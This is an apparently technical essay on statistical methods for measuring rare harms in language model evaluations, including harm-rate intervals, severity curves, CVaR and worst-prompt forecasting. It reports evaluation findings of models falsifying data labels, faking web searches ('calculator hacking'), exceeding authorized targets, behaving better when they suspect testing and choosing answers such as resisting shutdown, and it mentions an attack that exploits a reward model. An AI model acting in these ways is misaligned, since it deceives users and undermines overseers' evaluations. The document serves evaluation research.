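Different prompts can be related too, for instance when a tester writes twenty versions of the same request. Miller found this problem in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error 3.05 times larger. The design effect is the square of that ratio, 9.3, so the test was about as informative as 1,030 independent questions.

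When a test finds no harm, the tester cannot estimate $\rho$ because every response received the same score. Suppose the tester samples 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts and none is harmful. Treating the responses as independent gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the rate of harm. But if one prompt in a hundred always elicited harm, the true rate would be 1%, and a sample of 100 prompts would miss all such prompts 37% of the time. Without assumptions about how harm is distributed across prompts, the tester has to use the number of prompts as $n$, which gives a limit of about 3%.

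The per-prompt tail still requires repeated sampling.

### Frequency at every severity

A single threshold can hide the difference between a mild failure and a disaster. Repeating the count at every threshold gives a severity curve,

$$S(\tau)=P(C>\tau),$$

which falls as the threshold rises and reaches $\alpha$ at the VaR. A logarithmic vertical axis is best, because on an ordinary one 0.1% and 0.001% both look like zero.

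Two models' curves can cross. Suppose that a tester rates 100,000 responses from each of two models on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Severity | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 2,000 | 800 |
| 2 or higher | 300 | 150 |
| 3 or higher | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 |

A paper that counted every harmful response would report that D reduces harm by 60%, but at the highest level, D is harmful twelve times as often. The counts of 1 and 12 are small but unlikely to be due to chance. If the rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

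Checking four thresholds gives a tester four chances of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% error rate among the thresholds, which raises the zero-failure limit at each from about $3/n$ to $4.4/n$. Alternatively, the tester can name one threshold in advance as the main result and treat the rest of the curve as descriptive.

A severity curve requires only that the scorer rank responses correctly by severity. It doesn't matter whether a 4 is twice or a thousand times as bad as a 2, so the curve works for human ratings and for judges with a few labeled levels.

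### How developers report harm rates

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of requests that violated the company's usage policy. The rate was 98.45% (± 0.46%) in standard thinking mode and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking. If these are 95% margins, each mode's figure corresponds to about 2,770 independent responses.

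Treating the two modes as independent tests gives the overall margin. If Anthropic used the same requests in both modes, the correct margin could be as large as 0.41 points. Because every request in this test was a violation, the 1.24% rate of harmful responses does not estimate how often the model causes harm in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's harmless response rate was slightly lower than that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Its results on election integrity were also slightly lower but "within the margin of error". The test therefore did not establish a decline, although a test with a wide margin of error could easily miss one.

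OpenAI's card for Astra has counts at several severity levels. The company reconstructed 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent, and gave each one to both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor then rated any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The ranges in the table are exact 95% intervals calculated from the published counts.

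| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| 3 or higher | 73 tasks, 0.135% (0.106% to 0.169%) | 34 tasks, 0.063% (0.043% to 0.088%) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Astra received 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69%. Accounting for the pairing of tasks could only narrow this interval, but accounting for related tasks from the same employee or project could widen it. The result is good evidence of an improvement but weaker evidence that severe behavior declined more than mild behavior, because flags at severity 1 or 2 fell by 30%, which is at the edge of the interval. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, which rules out severity-4 rates above about 1 in 18,000 tasks for each model, if the monitor would have recognized such behavior.

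These intervals account only for sampling error. They don't include errors that arise because simulated tasks differ from real ones, and those can be large. One misbehavior Williams and colleagues tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Their simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2.

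A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol.

Some results are published as a zero without the number of trials. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that Astra went beyond its authorized target in "0% of cases" in a test with very difficult or impossible tasks, while Sol did so in 48%. Readers need the number of trials to work out how high the true rate could be. With no violations in 100 trials, it could be as high as 3%; with none in 10,000, it could be as high as 0.03%. The system card warns that a rate of zero in what appears to be the same test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. The test had only two planted unauthorized targets, so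 even a very large number of runs would provide little information about others.

The card's largest sample for a single scenario comes from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17% (exact interval 0.10% to 0.27%). When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below 0.015%. Both estimates are precise, but they cover only one task with two sets of instructions. Apollo also found that Astra often expressed awareness of being tested, and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

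## Measuring the average of the worst outcomes

CVaR reflects how severe the worst responses are, which a count of harmful responses does not. But it takes more responses to estimate than a mean does, and it depends on the scorer's actual numbers, not only on whether they cross a threshold.

### From scored responses to an estimate

If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, the CVaR estimate from $n$ independent responses is the average of the $\alpha n$ highest costs. With 10,000 responses and $\alpha=0.01$, that is the average of the top 100. The VaR estimate is the next cost down, the 9,900th-lowest. For rewards, both estimates count from the low end instead.

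If $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the last cost included gets a partial weight. With 250 responses and $\alpha=0.01$, $\alpha n$ is 2.5, so the tester adds the two highest costs and half of the third, then divides by 2.5. A cruder version counts the last cost in full. *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (Zwingmann and Holzmann, 2016) shows that the two versions differ by at most the VaR divided by $\alpha n$. This is negligible in a large sample, but at $\alpha n=2.5$ the bound is 40% of the VaR.

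The estimate also needs an interval. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the costs within the worst $\alpha$. In large samples,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big)\approx\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}.$$

In *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Hong, Hu and Liu (2014) express the same quantity as the variance of $(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)_+$ divided by $\alpha^2n$. If exactly $\alpha n$ responses always landed in the true tail, the variance would be $s^2/(\alpha n)$, as for any average of $\alpha n$ scores. In practice, the number of responses in the tail varies from sample to sample, and the squared gap between CVaR and VaR accounts for this variation.

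Suppose 10,000 responses have a VaR of 6 and a CVaR of 8 at the 1% level, and the 100 worst scores have a standard deviation of 2. The CVaR estimate has a variance of $(4+0.99\times4)/100=0.08$ and a standard error of 0.28, so its 95% interval runs from 7.45 to 8.55. Treating the 100 worst scores as an ordinary sample would give a standard error of 0.20 and an interval almost 30% too narrow.

The difference between two such models' CVaR estimates has a standard error of about 0.40 if their scores are independent. The CVaR would have to fall by about 1.1, from 8 to 6.9, for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

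Actuaries face the same problem when they set insurance reserves. In *Variance of the CTE Estimator* (2005), Manistre and Hancock derived a simple large-sample variance formula for actuaries to use. CTE, or conditional tail expectation, is another name for CVaR. In a follow-up, *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"* (2008), they warned that no set of formulas works in all circumstances and recommended checking the approximation for each application.

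The formula does not require a smooth distribution. Zwingmann and Holzmann prove that the CVaR estimate is approximately normal in large samples if the tail has a finite second moment and the distribution has no jump or flat stretch at the VaR. A scorer that labels each response harmful or harmless can violate the second condition. For the earlier model B, which scores 100 on 1% of its responses and 0 on the rest, the CVaR at 1% is 100. The estimate can never exceed 100, and it falls below 100 whenever fewer than 1% of the sampled responses are harmful, so a symmetric interval would describe its error badly.

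### How many more responses than a mean needs

For normally distributed costs with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, the VaR at $\alpha=0.01$ is 2.326, the CVaR is 2.665 and the variance within the tail is 0.097. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{0.097+0.99\times0.339^2}{0.01\,n}\approx\frac{21}{n}.$$

The variance of a sample mean is $1/n$, so the CVaR needs about 21 times as many responses as the mean for the same margin of error. A 95% margin of ±0.1 takes 384 responses for the mean and about 8,100 for the CVaR. At $\alpha=0.05$, the CVaR needs about 6 times as many responses as the mean.

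Normal scores are a favorable case, so the next table gives the multiple for three distributions with heavier tails. The probability that a score exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t}$ for the exponential, $e^{-\sqrt t}$ for the Weibull, and $t^{-3}$ for the power law (with $t\ge1$). Under the power law, doubling $t$ therefore divides the probability by eight.

| Tail level | Normal | Exponential | Weibull | Power law |
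|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 4 | 19 | 59 | 60 |
| α = 0.05 | 6 | 39 | 165 | 194 |
| α = 0.01 | 21 | 199 | 1,515 | 2,865 |

These multiples assume the same absolute margin for the CVaR as for the mean, which is demanding because heavier tails also make the CVaR larger. For a standard error of 5% of the CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$, the tester instead needs about 2,500 responses if costs are exponential and about 17,700 if they follow a power law.

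### When the variance is infinite

Some tails are so heavy that the normal interval does not apply. Suppose the probability of a loss above $t$ falls like $t^{-a}$. The CVaR is finite when $a$ is above 1, but its estimate has a finite variance only when $a$ is above 2. *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) gives the same limits in terms of the tail index $\gamma=1/a$. Necir et al. (2010) point out that the usual normal result does not cover losses with an infinite second moment. Software will still produce an interval without warning, because any finite sample has a finite standard deviation.

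More data still reduces the error in this range, but slowly. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study costs for which $\mathbb{E}[C^{1+\lambda}]\le M$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They find that the error shrinks like $n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$. Halving the error takes 4 times as many responses when the variance is finite, 8 times as many at $\lambda=0.5$, and 32 times as many at $\lambda=0.25$.

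Their published error bound for the ordinary estimator is too optimistic to use as an interval. It limits the overestimate, with probability $1-\delta$, to

$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\,M^{1/(1+\lambda)}\Big(\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.5$, $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, and a model has a cost of 464 on one response in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its true CVaR is 0.46. A test of 1,000 responses has a 9.5% chance of including at least one harmful response, which makes the estimate at least 4.64, an error of about 4.2. The formula allows an error of only 3.1 at 95% confidence, so it fails almost twice as often as it should. Because the formula uses the logarithm of $1/\delta$, the allowed error grows too slowly as the required confidence rises when a single extreme cost can dominate the average.

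Two modified estimators limit the influence of such costs. Mulumudi and colleagues propose capping every cost at $(Mn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$, which is 100 in this example. They also analyze a median-of-means method, which splits the responses into separate groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also uses truncation for heavy-tailed data.

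Both remedies make sense when extreme values may be recording errors, but in a safety test the extreme value may be the response that matters most. If only one group in ten contains a catastrophic answer, that answer has little or no effect on the median. Testers who use either method should also report the uncapped CVaR and read the worst-scoring responses.

Mulumudi and colleagues prove that a single observation from a heavy tail can also reverse the sample ranking of two options, such as two models, even if one has a clearly lower true CVaR. A quick check is to remove the worst response and recalculate the CVaRs and their ranking. In the earlier example, which averages the worst 100 responses, a single value of 206 would account for 2 of the 8 points of CVaR, and the interval would depend almost entirely on that response.

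### Are reward scores heavy-tailed?

The evidence on real reward models is thin. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, a different team from the one behind risk-aware DPO, prove results for "sub-Weibull" rewards. These satisfy

$$P(|R|\ge t)\le2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$$

for some scale $K$. A value of $\theta=2$ corresponds to normal-like tails and $\theta=1$ to exponential ones, while values below 1 are the paper's heavy-tailed case. The expected maximum of $n$ such scores grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$.

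The paper also proves that if rewards are sub-Weibull, limiting Rényi divergence limits how much training can raise the expected reward. Rényi divergence is an alternative to KL divergence that penalizes large changes in a response's probability more strongly. A limit on KL divergence does not always limit that increase when rewards are heavy-tailed.

All sub-Weibull rewards have finite variance, even when $\theta$ is far below 1, so the normal interval for CVaR still works for them in a large enough sample. The Weibull column above (where $\theta=0.5$) shows how large that sample may need to be. The proofs assume a sub-Weibull tail but don't establish which $\theta$ fits any particular reward model.

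The main experiments don't answer that question either, because their heavy tails are artificial. Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping each score's sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result.

With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score generally leveled off. The paper calls this score the "gold reward", but its source is another learned model, not people.

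In a further experiment, heavy tails arose without any transformation when the researchers trained a model to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored abnormally high. This attack produced extremes at the high end of the reward, but a test for harmful responses concerns the low end, so testers need to examine the tail of their own scores.

### Small samples make the tail look better

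The CVaR estimate is too low on average for costs and too high for rewards, so in both cases the model looks safer than it is. This happens because the estimate uses the threshold that minimizes Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula on each sample, and the average of these minimums cannot exceed the minimum of the averages, which is the true CVaR.

The bias is usually small in a pooled sample of 10,000. It matters much more for per-prompt tails, where the sample for each prompt may be tiny. With ten responses to a prompt and $\alpha=0.1$, the tail contains one response, so the estimate is the highest cost. For standard normal costs, the true CVaR is 1.75, but the estimate averages 1.54 with ten responses per prompt, 1.64 with 20, and 1.71 with 50.

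Adding prompts does not remove this bias. If 1,000 prompts each had this distribution of costs, the mean of their estimates would have a 95% interval of about 1.50 to 1.58, which is narrow but well below the true value.

The bias can be large when harm is rare. In the earlier case, where each prompt has a 1% chance of producing a response with a cost of 100, the per-prompt CVaR at 1% is 100. With ten responses per prompt, the estimate is 100 if any response is harmful and 0 otherwise, so it averages only 9.6. Even with 1,000 responses per prompt, the average is about 88.

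Comparing two models cancels the bias only if their scores have similarly shaped distributions and the test samples the same number of responses per prompt from each. A method that thins the tail changes the distribution's shape, so its measured benefit can be wrong even when the sample sizes match.

Splitting the sample is one way to avoid an overly favorable estimate. For each prompt, the tester chooses a threshold $\zeta$ from half of the responses and then calculates

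$$\zeta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\overline{(C-\zeta)_+}$$

on the other half, where the bar denotes an average. A threshold chosen on separate data cannot adapt to the scores it will be applied to, so the result is on average at or above the true CVaR. In the rare-harm example, the split estimate averages exactly 100. It is noisy for any single prompt, but across 1,000 prompts with ten responses each its standard error would be about 14.

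### Bootstrap intervals and guaranteed bounds

Many testers will prefer the bootstrap to the variance formula because it is easy to program. It draws $n$ scores from the sample with replacement, recalculates the CVaR, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. If the test includes several responses per prompt, each draw should select a prompt together with all its responses, since responses to the same prompt are related.

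As with harm rates, the bootstrap can't account for failures that the sample missed. Suppose one response in 2,000 has a harm score of 1,000 and the rest have a score of 0. The CVaR at 1% is then 50. A test of 1,000 responses has a 61% chance of finding no harmful response, in which case both the bootstrap and the variance formula would give an interval from 0 to 0.

No method can put an upper limit on CVaR without an assumption about the unseen costs. Whatever the sample size, a harm could be rare enough that the test would almost certainly miss it and severe enough to make CVaR arbitrarily large. VaR does not have this problem. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives bounds for VaR without restrictions on the tail, but its CVaR bounds assume that extreme costs become rare at least exponentially fast.

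Ranking the scores gives a simple interval for VaR. Out of 10,000 responses, the number that score worse than the true 1% VaR has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10, so a 95% interval for the VaR runs roughly from the 120th-worst score to the 80th-worst.

For CVaR, a known maximum cost $b$ is enough for a guarantee. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived widely used bounds of this kind. They rely on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the sample's distribution can be from the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true share of responses above any cost exceeds the observed share by at most

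$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The upper bound for CVaR assumes the worst within this limit. It assigns the maximum cost to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all responses and fills the rest of the tail with the highest observed costs:

$$U=\frac{\varepsilon\,b+(\alpha-\varepsilon)\,T}{\alpha},$$

where $T$ is the average of the top $(\alpha-\varepsilon)n$ costs. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\alpha$, the bound is simply $b$ and the test provides no information. At 95% confidence, avoiding this takes about 150 responses for $\alpha=0.1$, 600 for $\alpha=0.05$ and 15,000 for $\alpha=0.01$.

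Even beyond that point, a tight guarantee takes many samples. Suppose the earlier model, with a VaR of 6 and a CVaR of 8, has costs that fall off exponentially beyond the VaR and can't exceed 100. With 100,000 responses, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0039, so the bound assigns the maximum cost to 39% of the tail, and the upper limit for the CVaR is about 44. The large-sample formula gives a one-sided upper limit of 8.15.

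Thomas and Learned-Miller found their bounds tighter than Brown's earlier bounds in most of their tests. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, Thomas (2020) withdrew the original paper's claim that the upper bound does not depend on the maximum score. He also noted that the bound's width grows like $1/\alpha$ as $\alpha$ shrinks, compared with $1/\sqrt\alpha$ for Brown's. Brown's bound may therefore be preferable for very small tails, but it requires continuous scores with both a minimum and a maximum.

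*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one distribution using samples from another, and includes Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds as a special case. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) presents these bounds in a simpler form. In principle, a tester could use this method to allow for differences between test prompts and real ones. But at $\alpha=0.01$, the two score distributions would have to differ by much less than one percentage point at every score, which would be hard to show.

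For most tests, the bootstrap or the variance formula is the practical choice, along with a check that no single response dominates the average. A guaranteed bound is useful when the maximum possible value is close to the observed tail or the test is very large.

### Bounded scores can hide severity

A scorer with a fixed maximum makes a guaranteed bound possible, but it may also erase differences in severity that CVaR should measure. If a judge rates harm from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to any clear violation, a crude insult and working instructions for a poison may receive the same score. CVaR would then stay the same if fine-tuning replaced one with the other.

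In the extreme case, every harmful response scores 1 and every other response 0. If the rate of harm is $p$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min(p/\alpha,\,1),$$

which contains no more information than the rate itself, and sometimes less. At $\alpha=0.01$, models with harm rates of 2% and 5% both have a CVaR of 1. The estimated variance is also zero when every score in the tail is at the maximum, so the result looks perfectly precise. To reveal this problem, a tester should report the share of tail responses with the maximum score.

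Classifier probabilities saturate more gradually. A classifier usually converts a log-odds score to a probability using the same flattening curve as the Bradley–Terry model, so large differences between high scores become very small differences in probability.

Log-odds would restore the spread, but they still measure the classifier's confidence more than the severity of the harm. A classifier may assign a probability near 100% that an insult is toxic but only 70% that a subtly wrong drug dose is dangerous. The worst 1% by this score would be the most obvious violations and might not include the dangerous dose.

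### Different scorers give different CVaRs

Reward models have no common unit. If one language model has a CVaR of −3 under one reward model and another has a CVaR of −5 under a different reward model, we can't tell which language model has the worse tail. Rescaling fixes this only when one reward model's scores are a linear function of the other's. Even when two reward models rank every response identically, the language model with the lower CVaR under one can have the higher CVaR under the other.

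The power transformation that Zhang and colleagues used illustrates this, because it preserves the order of all scores. Suppose that model G's tail has two responses with costs of 2 each, while model H's has two with costs of 1 and 2.5. H has the lower CVaR, at 1.75 against 2. Raising each cost to the eighth power reverses the ranking, giving G a CVaR of 256 and H a CVaR of 763. The original and transformed scorers would still have the same accuracy on a test of how often each picks the better of two responses.

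Applying an increasing function to the scores applies the same function to VaR, so if two scorers rank outputs in the same order, the same model has the higher VaR under both. CVaR is an average, so the distances between scores must also be meaningful. It is most useful when people have tied the scores to consequences, for example by agreeing how many minor privacy leaks are as bad as one dangerous medical answer. Without such a scale, a tester can still compare two models' CVaRs under the same scorer, but the size of the difference has no clear interpretation.

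### Several tail levels

Reporting CVaR at a single value of $\alpha$ can hide a severe problem or exaggerate a small one, as the earlier model with a CVaR of 100 at 1% and 10 at 10% shows. Reporting it at 10%, 5% and 1% requires no extra samples because all three values come from the same scores. Each value should come with its interval and the number of responses in that tail.

The worst 1% of responses is part of the worst 5%, so results at the two levels don't independently confirm each other. When scores are normally distributed, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.77. If the few worst responses in a sample happen to be unusually mild, both estimates will look better. As with severity thresholds, the tester should choose one level in advance for the main comparison.

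The sample size limits how small $\alpha$ can usefully be. With 10,000 responses, the tail contains 1,000 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 100 at $\alpha=0.01$, but only 10 at $\alpha=0.001$. The interval around an average of ten extreme scores is very uncertain, so counting responses beyond a fixed threshold is more reliable at that level.

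## Finding the worst prompts and estimating behavior at deployment scale

Statistics over all responses show how bad a model's tail is, but not which prompts cause it. To find those prompts, a tester has to sample multiple responses to each of many prompts. Even a large test covers only a small fraction of the prompts a deployed model will receive, so the worst prompt in the test is probably not the worst one users will send.

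### How many prompts, and how many responses to each

The zero-failure bound also applies to a single prompt. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 29 responses for a prompt that fails 10% of the time and 299 for one that fails 1% of the time. With only ten responses per prompt, the tester would miss a prompt that fails 1% of the time nine times out of ten.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much repeated sampling can matter. It tested five small open models on 313 undisguised harmful requests, taking one response per request at temperature 0, then 10,000 per request at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

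| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models can also change with sample size. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but on more after 1,000 responses per request.

A language model judged which responses were harmful, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 responses per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a model that never failed would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's share was only 17.9%, which suggests that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one response in 50,000. If it errs equally often on every model, false alarms can't explain most of the two Llama models' failures.

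The number of prompts matters in the same way. If one prompt in 1,000 fails half the time, a test of 100 prompts has a 10% chance of including such a prompt, and a test of 3,000 has a 95% chance. The same model will therefore usually have a worse "worst prompt" on the larger test. Worst prompts from two tests are comparable only if both tests drew the same number of prompts from the same distribution and sampled each prompt the same number of times.

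When the total number of responses is fixed, sampling each prompt more times means testing fewer prompts. Suppose again that 1% of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, and that the tester can sample 10,000 responses in total.

| Prompts × responses | Failure-prone prompts included | Of these, expected to fail at least once | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
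| 1,000 × 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.15% |
| 100 × 100 | 1 | 1 | 37% |

Sampling one response per prompt finds the largest number of failing prompts, but it gives a very imprecise estimate of each prompt's failure rate. After one failure in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

Testing in two stages avoids most of this conflict. The tester could sample one response to each of 8,000 different prompts, which would produce about eight failures, and then sample each failing prompt another 250 times. That is enough to narrow the estimate for a prompt that fails 10% of the time to between roughly 7% and 14%. However, the second stage measures only the selected prompts. Prompts that fail often are more likely to be selected, so the average failure rate of the selected prompts is much higher than the average over all prompts.

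### Why the apparent worst prompt looks too bad

The second stage also has to use new responses. Suppose that 1,000 prompts all fail exactly 1% of the time and that a tester samples each one 100 times. Most prompts will show zero, one or two failures, but some will show more by chance. The highest count has about a 55% chance of being 5 and about a 35% chance of being 6, so the apparent worst prompt will usually seem to fail five or six times as often as it really does.

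A confidence interval does not reveal the problem. For 5 failures in 100 responses, the exact interval is 1.6% to 11.3%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. The interval is valid for a prompt chosen in advance, but this tester chose the prompt because its failure count was high. In 100 fresh responses to the same prompt, the tester would expect about one failure.

The same bias can make a useless fine-tuning method look effective. Suppose the baseline and the new model both fail 1% of the time on every prompt. About 18 of the 1,000 prompts will show four or more baseline failures, with an average measured failure rate of 4.2%. On those 18 prompts, the new model will fail about 1% of the time, an apparent reduction of three quarters. The tester can avoid this error by collecting fresh responses from both models on the selected prompts and ignoring the responses used to select them.

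Estimates of the prompt tail have this bias too. In the example, the worst 1% of prompts are ten prompts with an apparent failure rate of about 4.4%, although their true rate is 1%. A small sample therefore makes the model look less safe than it is, which is the opposite of its effect on CVaR within a prompt. The tester can reduce this bias by using half of the responses to pick the ten worst prompts and the other half to measure their failure rate. The result is on average no higher than the true prompt tail, because a noisy ranking can't pick worse prompts than the true ranking would. The ordinary estimate is on average no lower than the true value, so reporting both gives a rough range for the prompts in the test.

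### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a test

Prompts that the test never included are a harder problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to estimate how bad the worst of them will be. The method starts from a prompt's elicitation probability $p(x)$, the probability that a response to prompt $x$ shows the behavior of interest. A prompt that has never failed in testing can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, which a count of failures would not show.

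The forecast concerns the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that one prompt in $n$ reaches:

$$P\big(p(X)\ge Q(n)\big)=\frac1n.$$

This is the VaR of the elicitation probabilities at $\alpha=1/n$, roughly the highest probability to expect among $n$ prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, a tester can estimate $Q(100)$ directly but not $Q(100{,}000)$.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out values near zero. They then assume that among high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls along a straight line:

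$$\log P(\psi(X)>t)\approx a\,t+b,\qquad a<0.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares and extend it to the point where the share is $1/n$. In terms of the original probabilities, this means that

$$-\log Q(n)=A\,n^{-c}$$

for positive constants $A$ and $c$, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst elicitation probability by the same factor.

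For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, which is 2/3 of its earlier size, so the forecast continues as follows.

| Prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
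| 1 million | −1.19 | 6.5% |

We would expect a model that never visibly failed in the test to fail regularly on its worst prompt in a million. The forecast is also sensitive to the measured values. If the value at 1 in 1,000 had been $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the factor would be 5/6 and the forecast for a million prompts would be 0.13%, fifty times lower. With 1,000 test prompts, the ten highest scores cover this range, from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, so a few unusual prompts can change the forecast substantially.

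The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under broad conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which makes the line straight. They justify this partly by analogy with the way language models improve predictably with more training, so the assumption needs support from data.

The same line gives two other forecasts. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once:

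$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big).$$

Aggregate risk can be high even if no prompt is individually dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with one particular sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They then made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

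In a second group of experiments, the prompts were 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant, and the behavior was choosing the misaligned answer, such as resisting shutdown, to a multiple-choice question. The baseline in both groups fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

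| Forecast | Line through top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst prompt, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line is clearly better than the normal distribution, which shows the value of modeling the tail separately. But an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500. Most forecasts were useful, but the method provides no interval to show which ones were far off.

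The much smaller errors for misaligned choices partly reflect the scale, since probabilities near 1 can't differ by many powers of ten. In the most relevant cases, where no test prompt reached 50%, the average error in the probability itself was 0.14, modestly better than the normal distribution's 0.18.

Underestimates are the dangerous errors. The line underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of the substance forecasts, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

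The probability of one exact sentence is also a narrow measure, because a model can give the same information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 prompts, sampling 100 or 500 responses to each and checking them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for reporting the worst prompt in the test. This is the most realistic result in the paper, but a keyword can appear in a harmless response, and the deployment sets had at most 10,000 prompts.

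Sampling every prompt hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. The line depends only on the ten highest scores, so Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling prompts that are unlikely to score in the top ten. Testers who do this should score the final ten again on new responses, because the selection bias described above would otherwise raise their scores.

### Future prompts and rare kinds of prompt

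All these experiments drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study how the forecasts hold up when users change their behavior or attackers adapt to the model. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would require a factor of a million.

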